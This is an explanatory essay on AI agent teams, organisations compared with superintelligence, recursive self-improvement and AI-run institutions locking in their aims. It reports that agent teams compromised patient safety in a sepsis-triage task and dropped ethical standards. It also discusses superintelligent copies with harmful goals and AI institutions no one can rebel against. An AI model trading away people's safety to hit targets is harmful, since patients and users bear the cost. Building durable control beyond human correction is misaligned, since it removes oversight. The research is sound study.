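Agents can also behave worse in a team than alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the required 27 at $4,000 each while discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

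With the stronger models, a program written by a team of one manager and eight programmers caught a much smaller share of cases than a single agent's program did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models, about 35 for the next two, and no more than about five for the two weakest. Stronger models do not always have larger gaps, however. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of between 12 and 17.

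Srinivasan and colleagues attributed much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for somebody else. Each programmer handled one part. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, to notice that it would harm patients and, when they did notice, to try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety, and accounting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to four points. The explanation is convincing for sepsis but less so for the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The labels may also be biased, because the AI model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had ended.

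Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Telling every programmer that safety was their personal responsibility did not reliably help on the sepsis task either. The most reliable remedy was to appoint one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. This brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task and nearly back to it on the news task, except with one model.

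The teams missed more cases, but their programs were also cheaper, so they had struck a different balance between the same two aims rather than become less skilled. An earlier study by Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found the same tendency across 12 consulting and software tasks. Teams were better at reaching business goals but worse at keeping to the ethical standards their members followed when working alone. This supports the idea that a collective agent's aims can differ from its members' aims, even when the members are all copies of one another.

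*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied groups of AI agents that had no common aim from the start. Each agent served a different user, and all of them drew on one limited resource. The study compared these groups with a single coordinator that served every user, in 77 scenarios across four environments. In one environment, between four and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Groups of Claude Opus 5 agents completed work worth 7 per cent of the best possible total when they could not message each other, and 30 per cent when they could. The coordinator completed work worth 64 per cent.

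Agents in larger groups were also more likely to do nothing. As groups grew from four agents to 16, the share that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Messages often arrived too late to matter. When groups placed a joint food order or booked a trip, one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. Another agent had nearly always sent this request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had it in view in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. Krush's analysis likewise reached the voters on the World's chess team too late. Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed Opus 5 cases with a rule that blocked any order until the agent had read its messages. The group honoured the request in 73 per cent of these cases, compared with 46 per cent in reruns without the rule.

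Other remedies were just as simple, because the agents were already capable of good results but had not been told what the group should put first. Agents competing to get their software changes approved before a deadline reached 97 per cent of the best possible value once they had a lead agent and a common order of priority. This was slightly more than the coordinator had achieved without that order. In a simulated clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 group's success from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3 per cent.

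### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

The strongest candidate for something new came in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The proof shows that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on it.

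OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) outlines how the company set groups of agents to work on all the open prize problems on 1 September, using a new, unreleased model. Nobody knew whether the fluid equations could break down, so OpenAI asked some groups to prove that the equations could and others that they could not. It also set some easier problems. A group of nearly 100 agents solved one of these, a similar question about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours.

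OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the new result. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used its coding tool, Codex, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. It switched the agents to a better version of the model partway through. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to put it into a form that a computer could check.

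The agents working on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they did much more reasoning than communicating. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". OpenAI's announcement does not describe how the 10,000 agents divided the proof among themselves.

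The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes how much credit OpenAI deserves. He and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year using Claude and Codex, and made a breakthrough in August. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Buckmaster said that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after news of their work had reached the company. He also said that OpenAI did not answer when asked whether it had trained its model on their Codex sessions. OpenAI acknowledges that rumours of a solution prompted its effort. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work, though it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

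The dispute matters here even if OpenAI is right on every point. A rumour that someone has solved a famous problem is valuable because others can learn from it that the problem is within reach, and the agents did not get this information by being well organised.

Organisation clearly made the work faster. If 10,000 agents had all run for 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours, or about a century for one agent. Organisation also let OpenAI pursue opposite answers at the same time and pass a discovery by 100 agents to thousands of others. The agents were organised more like Wang and colleagues' parallel teams than like one enormous team, because separate groups explored on their own and exchanged ideas only occasionally. But people made several of the key decisions, including which problems to attempt and when to concentrate on one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1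 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

To find out whether organisation also extended what the model could do, OpenAI would have to run the same model, with the same total number of tokens, both as 10,000 agents that never communicate and as one agent that works for much longer. It has not published either comparison.

### How much depends on the members

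Teams with more capable agents did better in nearly every study. Kim and colleagues found this across all the team structures. In web research, the ability of the searching agents mattered more than that of the coordinating agent. OpenAI credited its Navier–Stokes effort partly to a sudden improvement in its model, and its agents had another upgrade before they finished.

Good organisation can make up for some lack of ability. Wang and colleagues compared teams of a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger one. On the formal proof, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent beat one team of ten small agents. But when eight small teams were compared with five GPT-5.6 Sol agents at the same total cost, the best team scored 52.0 and the best single agent 47.9. The small teams won on four of the eight tasks compared at equal cost. When Wang and colleagues used a stronger model in the teams, teamwork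 added little on tasks that a single agent already did well, but still helped on hard ones. As models improve, organisation will therefore probably help on harder tasks than it does now.

Capable agents also need good organisation. Claude Mythos Preview was the strongest model in the sepsis study, but its performance fell the most when it worked in a team. Each team consisted of copies of one model, so the results also show that structure itself affects performance. With the same members and budget, changing the structure could nearly double the success rate or cut it by more than two-thirds, depending on the task.

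There is less evidence that agent teams improve their own organisation. In Wang and colleagues' teams, useful habits spread without instruction. On one task, after one agent began announcing its experiments before running them, 88 per cent of its teammates did the same. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites an Anthropic report of a team that had only messaging tools and arranged itself into two tiers to write formal proofs, with about a dozen agents leading the rest. On a different task, agents using the same model formed no hierarchy. These teams adapted their methods to the work, but neither result shows that adapting once made them better at adapting again, as recursive self-improvement would require.

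## Whether organisations already resemble advanced AI systems

Teams of AI agents are a new kind of organisation, but some writers think that organisations of people were artificial intelligences long before computers existed. If they are right, the record of how companies and states behave, change and end is evidence about advanced AI, and people have had centuries of practice living with minds more capable than their own.

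### The case for likeness

In 2012 a user called sbenthall posted *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Many people on the forum feared that a clever enough machine would make itself more intelligent to help it reach its goals, until nobody could stop it. In sbenthall's view, organisations already behave this way. Economists model them as having preferences, and many are far better than any individual at achieving their goals. They also try to become more intelligent by hiring analysts, buying software and paying for AI research. The argument counts an organisation's computers as part of it, so the size of human brains does not limit its intelligence. On this view, anyone who fears superhuman intelligences with inhuman motives should already worry about organisations.

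Kuipers started from a standard textbook's definition of an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them. A company that reads its sales figures and changes its prices fits this definition. Its reasoning happens partly in fixed business processes and partly when one member proposes a decision and others check it against the company's goals. But he thought companies, unlike people, lack imagination, the ability to picture something that does not yet exist, and that Apple depended on Steve Jobs for it.

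Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, widened the comparison in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022). Machines, bureaucracies and markets all reduce a world too complicated for any one person to simple, standard inputs. A benefits office, for example, turns a family's troubles into boxes on a form, and a market turns a bad harvest into a price. The political scientist Henry Farrell takes a similar view of AI, markets and bureaucracies. Sahay (2026), in *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, likens the picture of society they produce to a "lossy JPG", an image file that saves space by discarding detail. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Cosma Shalizi use the similarity between AI and these institutions to lower expectations, arguing that AGI does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

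Calling a market an intelligence stretches the word. The price of wheat combines what thousands of farmers and bakers know, but the market has no goal of its own, so it is not an agent under List's conditions. The machine that worried people on LessWrong has goals and acts on them, so a company or a state is a closer comparison.

### How broad and how high

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, told sbenthall that organisations were not versatile enough to count as superintelligences. He argued that a superintelligence would have to match or beat people at almost every skill, including music, mathematics and persuasion. Some organisations are better than most people at drilling oil wells, but Muehlhauser knew of none that was better at everything.

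The post's answer was that only the skills relevant to an organisation's goals should count. This is too generous, because a chess program would then be broadly intelligent if its only goal was to win at chess. One reader suggested a better standard, the ability to learn new skills. A person can learn to play the flute, but Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could not. In reply, sbenthall wrote that an organisation can hire a flute player if it needs one.

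That is a good answer on breadth, since a rich organisation can hire people with almost any human skill. But the flute playing it gets will be no better than a human's. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, made the same point about rockets in 2018. A company can combine an engine expert with an aerodynamics expert and so have broader skills than any one engineer, but it is no better at aerodynamics than its best specialist.

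Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, set a much higher bar in *From AGI to ASI*. They define AGI as a system that performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must do so within a year on virtually all problems. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build an ASI and ask it for the answer.

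No organisation of people can pass this test, because it would have to outperform the best organisation that anyone could assemble. An organisation of AIs could pass it, since Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of interacting copies. They also list large groups of AI agents as one of four possible routes from AGI to ASI. OpenAI's agents outdid a whole research field on the Navier–Stokes problem, but an ASI would have to do the same in almost every field.

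The 2012 post compared organisations with individuals, so it could be right about organisations even though they fall far short of ASI. That leaves open how much organisations outperform individuals, and at what kind of work.

### Work that does not split up

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, answered that organisations are superhuman only at work they can divide among many people. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, part of an online reference work on AI, gives his examples. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had needed to play the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player, and it would have lost to the world champion. Yudkowsky also cites Garry Kasparov's chess win against the World, a large team of online players.

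He thinks business strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, so companies are usually worse strategists than their cleverest employee, and often worse than their chief executive. He offers no data for this, but it fits the experiments in which groups beat their average member but not their best. However, those groups had worked together for hours rather than years.

Miles used a simple model to show why adding people helps so little. Suppose the quality of one person's ideas follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and a company always picks the best idea that anyone suggests. The expected quality of the chosen idea is then:

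| People | Expected best idea |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 1,000,000 | 197 |

Miles quoted smaller gains than these, but the curve flattens in the same way. The best idea from a million people is less than twice as good as one person's average idea. The model also overstates the advantage of companies, since real colleagues tend to have similar ideas and managers do not always recognise the best one.

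Miles's model leaves out the pooling of partial answers that Lorge and Solomon described, which matters more when a problem has many steps. Suppose a solution needs ten steps in a row, and each person has a 30 per cent chance of finding any given step. One person will find all ten with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Ten people who share each step as they find it will succeed with probability (1 − 0.7¹⁰)¹⁰, or about 75 per cent. Ten people who work separately and submit whole solutions, as in the model, will almost certainly fail. A company can therefore reach answers that no member is likely to reach alone, if somebody can recognise each step as correct.

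Miles thinks the real limit on organisations is their ability to recognise good ideas. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators thought was a mistake, but it helped win the game. A committee of Go experts would probably have rejected that move if someone had suggested it. But organisations do not always have to judge an idea in advance. A drug company can test a compound on patients and adopt it because they recover, even if nobody can explain why it works. Trials like this are slow and expensive, and a company cannot run one on a decision it faces only once, such as whether to merge.

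### Speed, communication and copying

A group can get through more work than a person, but it cannot think faster. Miles explained this with two terms from computer networks. Throughput is how much gets through in a given time, and latency is how long one item takes. A ten-terabyte disk that spends two days in the post carries data more than 8,000 times as fast as an old dial-up connection, but the first byte takes two days to arrive. Similarly, companies can finish enormous projects, but an urgent decision takes at least as long as the slowest person who must agree to it. Miles thinks this delay is a large part of why governments can control companies. Software could have both high throughput and low latency.

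Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that increase with computing power. The table compares each with the closest thing an organisation of people can do.

| Advantage of digital minds | Nearest equivalent in an organisation |
| --- | --- |
| Reading and writing at very high speed | Many people reading at once, each at human speed |
| Faster thinking on faster hardware | None for people; only for its software |
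| Very large working memory | Large archives, which staff must search and read |
| Moving to a different computer | Replacing members and buildings one by one |
| Perfect copying, memories included | Manuals, training and branch offices |
| Direct sharing of what each copy learns | Meetings, reports and gossip |

Organisations come closest on the fourth row, since perpetual succession lets a company outlast any of the people and buildings it depends on. They do worst on thinking speed, copying and sharing.

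Readers of the 2012 post argued about whether any large system can avoid communication overhead. One described a database spread over n servers whose total communication grows in proportion to n log n. Going from a thousand servers to a billion would then only triple the communication per server. Another replied that distant servers still have to wait for signals, which cannot travel faster than light. Looking up a record is also much easier to divide than a discussion. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the number of turns AI agents took grew with about the 1.7th power of team size, much faster than n log n, so being software is not enough to avoid this overhead.

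The largest difference between organisations and advanced AI systems may be that organisations are much harder to copy. The essayist Gwern Branwen asked in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* why the best companies do not reproduce until their descendants fill the economy. Companies vary and the weaker ones fail, so they meet two of the three conditions for evolution, variation and selection, but they lack inheritance. Nobody can duplicate a company's people, and most of its knowledge is in their heads.

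A formula that animal breeders use shows how much this matters. The improvement from one generation to the next is

R = h² × S,

where S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, and h² is the share of their advantage that the offspring inherit. Suppose successful companies are 10 per cent better than average, and the companies that imitate them inherit a twentieth of that advantage. Each generation is then 0.5 per cent better than the last, and 20 generations bring a gain of about 10 per cent. With perfect copying, each generation would be 10 per cent better, and the twentieth would be almost seven times as good as the start.

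Franchises are a partial exception. A fast-food chain can reproduce a restaurant thousands of times because it has reduced the work to rules that new staff can learn in days, but it cannot reproduce its head office in the same way. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, argued in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) that a company staffed by AIs could, by copying its best engineer or a whole successful team, including the skills that nobody has written down. But Fortuna and Bertalanič found that copies tend to share their mistakes, so a thousand copies of one excellent manager would all have the same blind spots.

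### Unity of aims

Yudkowsky also argues that the people in a company do not always work towards the same goal. An executive may turn down a profitable crime because the company would keep the money and the executive would go to prison. Even tobacco companies, which Yudkowsky thinks have behaved like psychopaths towards outsiders, employ people who would refuse to help destroy the world. A superintelligence with a harmful goal might have nobody inside it who would refuse, and it could run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly.

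Organisations try to unify their members' aims with bonuses, shares and appeals to national identity, as sbenthall pointed out. A critic on the forum answered that the number of these methods shows how poorly each of them works. They also leave a gap between what leaders want and what their organisations do. For example, in September 2026, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily. The same weekend, the company described how it was using AI to speed up its research.

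However, identical members do not necessarily share an aim. When Srinivasan and colleagues built teams from copies of one model, the teams compromised patient safety more than a single copy did. The agents available in 2026 do not cooperate perfectly with their own copies by default, so designers would have to make them do so.

Division within an organisation can also make its aims more stable. Kuipers noted that checks and balances stop even a founder or chief executive from changing a large corporation's priorities very much. He thought that selection gives corporations a drive to survive, because those that fail to gather and protect wealth disappear, but that a robot has this drive only if it is designed with one.

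Yudkowsky disagrees both with people who conclude from the likeness that superintelligence will be no more dangerous than companies and with those who conclude that companies are the real danger. A company competes with rivals of similar size under governments whose officials think as fast as its staff, and these limits might not restrain an AI that thought thousands of times faster. The harm that companies do also doesn't show that AI is safe. The comparison is more useful for studying particular questions, such as how a group loses sight of its members' values, than for judging danger in general.

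### Whether a short life shows low intelligence

Half of a typical group of listed companies disappears within about a decade, which seems a poor record for a superior intelligence. In the discussion of the 2012 post, one critic challenged the other side to name a leading company that had lasted for centuries, as even mediocre states do. The other side replied that lifespan is irrelevant, because buyers can reuse the parts of a defunct company and its expertise can outlive it. The critic answered that, other things being equal, a longer life should help a company make money by giving it more reputation, more experience and more time for its investments to pay off.

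How long something lasts is evidence of its intelligence only if lasting is one of its goals. Most listed companies exist to make money for their owners, and selling the company is often the best way to do that. Mergers and acquisitions account for nearly half of exits, and shareholders who accept a high price have not failed. AI developers also retire models within a few years of release, usually because they have built better ones, and people don't take this as a sign that the retired models lacked intelligence.

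Even bankruptcy is only weak evidence that a particular company was badly run. Suppose half of all companies are well run, with a hazard of 0.03 a year, and half are badly run, with a hazard of 0.06. Within ten years, 26 per cent of the well-run companies and 45 per cent of the badly run ones will end. Learning that a company ended in that time therefore lowers the chance that it was well run only from 50 to about 37 per cent.

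Long life is also poor evidence of high intelligence. Kongo Gumi kept building temples for centuries largely because temples kept needing repair. A fairer test would be whether organisations that clearly wanted to survive, and had the means, missed a way out that their own members could see. Yudkowsky thinks such misses are common, since people can often find a better strategy than their company's. This is a stronger argument against the intelligence of organisations than their short lives are.

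### The arithmetic of self-improvement

Self-improvement is the most important point of comparison, because the original fear about AI was of a machine that improves itself. A reader of the 2012 post claimed that organisations cannot use one improvement to fuel the next. sbenthall replied that software companies do this. A company that improves the program it uses to track bugs will fix later bugs faster, including those in the tracking program itself. Another reader gave the example of Eclipse, a programming tool whose developers use it to write Eclipse.

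The first reader then conceded that one improvement can lead to others, and argued instead about how strong this effect is. Suppose an improvement worth 1 leads to another worth r, which leads to another worth r², and so on. If r is below 1, the total approaches 1 / (1 − r), as it does for a cascade of changes inside an organisation.

| Improvements so far | Total if r = 0.9 | Total if r = 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
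| 10 | 6.5 | 15.9 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 1,164 |
| 100 | 10.0 | about 138,000 |

If r is 0.9, the total levels off at ten times the first improvement, but if r is 1.1, it grows without limit. So a bug tracker that helps improve itself need not lead to an explosion. The argument depends on whether an organisation's r is above or below 1.

Yudkowsky thinks companies fall far below advanced AI systems. They show little interest in improving how they think, and few have even set up internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on questions such as whether a project will finish on time. He suspects the results would embarrass overconfident managers. A more fundamental limit is that companies run on human brains, which they cannot redesign. Attempts to improve a company as a whole usually produce more rules and paperwork, which add to structural inertia.

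The time between improvements also matters. If a major reorganisation takes a company five years, 50 of them take 250 years, and very few companies last that long. Even an organisation with an r of 1.1 would probably end before the growth became dramatic. A program that could improve itself every week would complete 50 rounds in a year.

Companies and whole economies already grow exponentially, as another reader objected, but they grow partly by adding workers, machines and money, so their growth does not show that an organisation's own improvements are driving it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) removes this ambiguity by holding outside inputs fixed. It calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would speed up even with no more researchers or computers. In traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, the feedback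 from past ideas to new ones has been much weaker than this would require, so steady progress has needed ever more research.

### Whether AI laboratories change the answer

AI laboratories now use AI agents for much of their own research, and they can retrain those agents. To that extent, Yudkowsky's objection that an organisation cannot redesign the minds it runs on no longer applies. The post suggested that an organisation could buy a better brain by funding AI research. That is now a fair description of how these companies work, though it seemed far-fetched to many readers in 2012.

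In October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

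In September OpenAI estimated that its agents did about three days' work for every day that a human researcher worked, according to Kahn. But the agents did little high-level planning, and over the previous six months more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though OpenAI had also added a lot of computing power, so the agents may account for only part of the increase.

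The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on 11 weeks of work with internal data and interviews. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the increase, as Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. On those figures, the pace would have risen by only about a fifth without AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders cannot fully check the result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

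A faster pace shows that improvements feed on each other, but not that r is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the whole loop, which has three links:

- how much extra research effort improves algorithms, with an estimated strength of about 1, because effort and efficiency had both been roughly tripling each year;
- how much better algorithms raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, with an estimated strength of 6.5, so that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points;
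- how much each extra point raises the productivity of AI research.

The loop sustains itself if the product of the three is above 1, so the last link must be above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent more productivity per point. Cunningham and colleagues put it at roughly 9 per cent since coding agents arrived, based mainly on what engineers reported. That makes the product 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. The improvements in the series above would then add up to about two and a half times the first one, which is substantial but not an explosion.

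Cunningham and colleagues stress that these figures are very uncertain. The third link seems to be getting stronger, so the loop could pass 1 soon. But the first link may be weaker than they assumed. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than algorithms are improving, each unit of effort is achieving less.

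The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compares forecasts based on benchmarks with records of real work at OpenAI and Google. One forecast implied that the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability, 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's own records. Real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and some that staff give to agents may be impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are. But a research programme consists of real tasks, so Naam's comparison is good reason not to infer the strength of the loop from benchmarks alone.

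The unevenness in OpenAI's results could also limit how far the loop goes. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and agents can improve only one of them. Even if they cut that process's computing needs to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, unless the agents also learned to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. A laboratory going through one could look, from outside, much like one whose improvements had become self-sustaining.

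## Whether institutions run by AI could last indefinitely

An organisation staffed entirely by AI could outlast every human state and company without improving itself, as long as it kept its aims. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI would make it feasible for such an organisation to survive with its aims intact for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. It focuses on whether anyone could build such an institution and says much less about whether anyone would.

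They call the result lock-in, a state in which some feature of the future, such as who rules or which values they rule by, becomes very likely to persist for a very long time. The feature could be a dictator's wishes, a ban on certain weapons or a rule that elections settle every major question. A society that locked in the election rule could still keep changing its policies indefinitely.

### Four causes of instability

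Finnveden and colleagues name four things that have destabilised governments: foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological or social change, and internal rebellion. They argue that none of these has to destabilise an institution run by AGI.

Foreign intervention can take the form of invasion, which ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, or of milder pressure. Japan had almost given up guns during its long isolation, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would face no foreign intervention. But AGI does not create a world government, so the argument depends on most of the world's powers agreeing to set up something like one.

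As people age and die, a state gets new rulers and, more slowly, a whole new population, who may want different things. Software does not age, and an institution could keep copies of its AI staff in many places so that no single accident or assassin could remove them all.

New technology can favour people with new values. Farming made societies more hierarchical, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. Finnveden and colleagues expect this to stop once people or AIs have invented every major technology. It could stop sooner if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention would let a weaker group overtake it.

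Rebels usually need soldiers and officials to join them or stand aside. The rebellion that ended the East India Company's rule, for example, began among the Company's own troops. If an institution's soldiers, engineers and administrators were all AIs that shared its goals, it would not depend on anyone who might change sides.

The argument needs all four remedies to work almost perfectly. Suppose a state has a hazard of 0.5 per cent a year, which gives an average life of 200 years, and each of the four causes contributes a quarter of it. Removing three of them completely would raise the average to only 800 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, a constant hazard must be below

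ln 2 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.0000007,

or about 7 in 10 million a year. That is roughly 7,000 times lower than the state's.

### How much the deaths of rulers matter

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), called succession "the key to longevity" for totalitarian states. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping began moving China towards a market economy after Mao died. Caplan thought that such states could not simply raise loyal heirs in isolation, because future leaders had to learn about freer countries to keep up with them, and what they learned was demoralising. He therefore feared any technology that would solve the problem of succession.

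*Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) reports that Caplan also gave an 80 per cent chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if his attempts to extend his life had succeeded. Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, disagreed. He had used records of political leaders to estimate how much age adds to a ruler's risk of losing power. Without ageing, authoritarian rulers would stay in power about four years longer on average than the usual 12 or so. Few die at home in bed, and most fall to the dangerous people around them.

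The two estimates differ widely. If ageless dictators ruled for 16 years on average and faced a constant risk of losing power, the chance of one lasting the 65 years from Stalin's death to 2018 would be exp(−65/16), or less than 2 per cent. Caplan's 80 per cent requires a risk about 18 times lower. Stalin's risk was probably well below average because he had already killed most of his possible rivals, but an 18-fold difference is a large assumption.

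However, Sandberg measured how long rulers keep power, while Caplan was mainly concerned with what their regimes do afterwards. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* describes a study by Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime survived through the following year in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent when the ruler left in some other way, such as a coup or civil war. Coups and civil wars tend to happen to regimes that are already weak, which explains some of the gap. A ruler's death therefore seldom ends a regime, but it can change the regime's aims. Torigian (2023), in *A Hard Act to Follow*, disputes the usual account of how Khrushchev and Deng won power, but agrees that the successions after Stalin and Mao brought in more reform-minded leaders.

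So immortal rulers would do little to help a state survive but might do a lot to preserve its ideology. If a state has a 0.5 per cent chance of ending each year, and leaders' deaths account for a fifth of that risk, removing those deaths lowers the chance to 0.4 per cent and lengthens the state's average life only from 200 years to 250. That share may be growing, since the political scientist Jacob Nyrup found that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950. Sandberg's average is also weak evidence about the rare ruler with an exceptionally secure hold on power, who matters most for lock-in.

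### Copying a goal without errors

The case for lasting AI institutions has three steps: preserving information, executing intentions and preventing disruption. Writing already preserves information, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a new technology. An AI institution could store whole minds and consult them, such as human brains emulated in software or AIs that had spent a long time learning exactly what the founders wanted.

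Digital error correction would keep the stored minds intact. Its simplest form is to keep several copies and go with the majority. If each of three copies is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03 per cent.

Suppose each copy of a yes-or-no record has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong in a given year, and the institution compares the copies every year and repairs any that disagree with the majority. The chance that the majority is wrong in a given year is about 0.001 per cent with five copies and about 0.00003 per cent with seven. Seven copies would therefore have about a 71 per cent chance of preserving the record for a million years. Without the yearly repairs, damage would build up until the majority vote was meaningless. Better codes need far less duplication, but even with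 this crude method, the hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so going from a million operations to a trillion doubles it.

Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, accepts this part of the argument. It contrasts software with North Korea, where each new leader differed in personality, health and competence despite the regime's efforts to stay the same. One of its proposals for breaking a lock-in is to force the ruling AI to restart regularly. That might weaken the AI's control for a while, but a restart also restores its original goals, which is why Finnveden and colleagues recommend resets.

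The calculation for majority voting holds only if the copies make errors independently. Finnveden and colleagues think this is a fair assumption for small hardware faults, and they would store copies far apart to guard against earthquakes and meteors. But distance does not prevent the errors of judgement that copies of one model tend to share. Suppose each copy is still wrong 1 per cent of the time, but all of them share a tenth of those errors. A majority of three copies is then wrong about 0.12 per cent of the time, four times as often as before, and adding more copies cannot bring the rate below 0.1 per cent. If a shared error were fatal and had a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring each year, the institution would have a half-life of about 700 years. Estimates that Fortuna and Bertalanič collected from copies of the same model suggest that the true overlap could be much larger than a tenth.

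### Getting AIs to keep the goal

Error correction preserves whatever goal the AIs have, including one their designers gave them by mistake. Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storage and defence solid, but they are less certain that AIs can be made to pursue the intended goal and keep pursuing it.

"AGI and Lock-in" argues that alignment, or making AI do what its designers intend, would be easier for a dominant institution than it is for AI companies. The institution's AIs would need only human-level ability. It could ban faster but less trustworthy systems, which would give it time to study each design in great detail. Its AIs' values would also only need to be close to the founders' values, since the alternative is to hand power to successive generations of people with their own values.

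Even a perfect copy of the right goal can be misread. Suppose the founders told their AIs to preserve democracy, and people later learned to copy themselves as software. The instruction wouldn't settle whether each copy gets a vote. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting a stored mind from its original state, giving it only the facts it needs and asking it to decide. The institution could present the evidence to several copies of the mind in different orders. If their answers differed, it would know that something other than the facts was affecting them. It could refuse to consider any argument that kept changing the copies' minds. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophy and technological progress so that no unfamiliar question ever came up.

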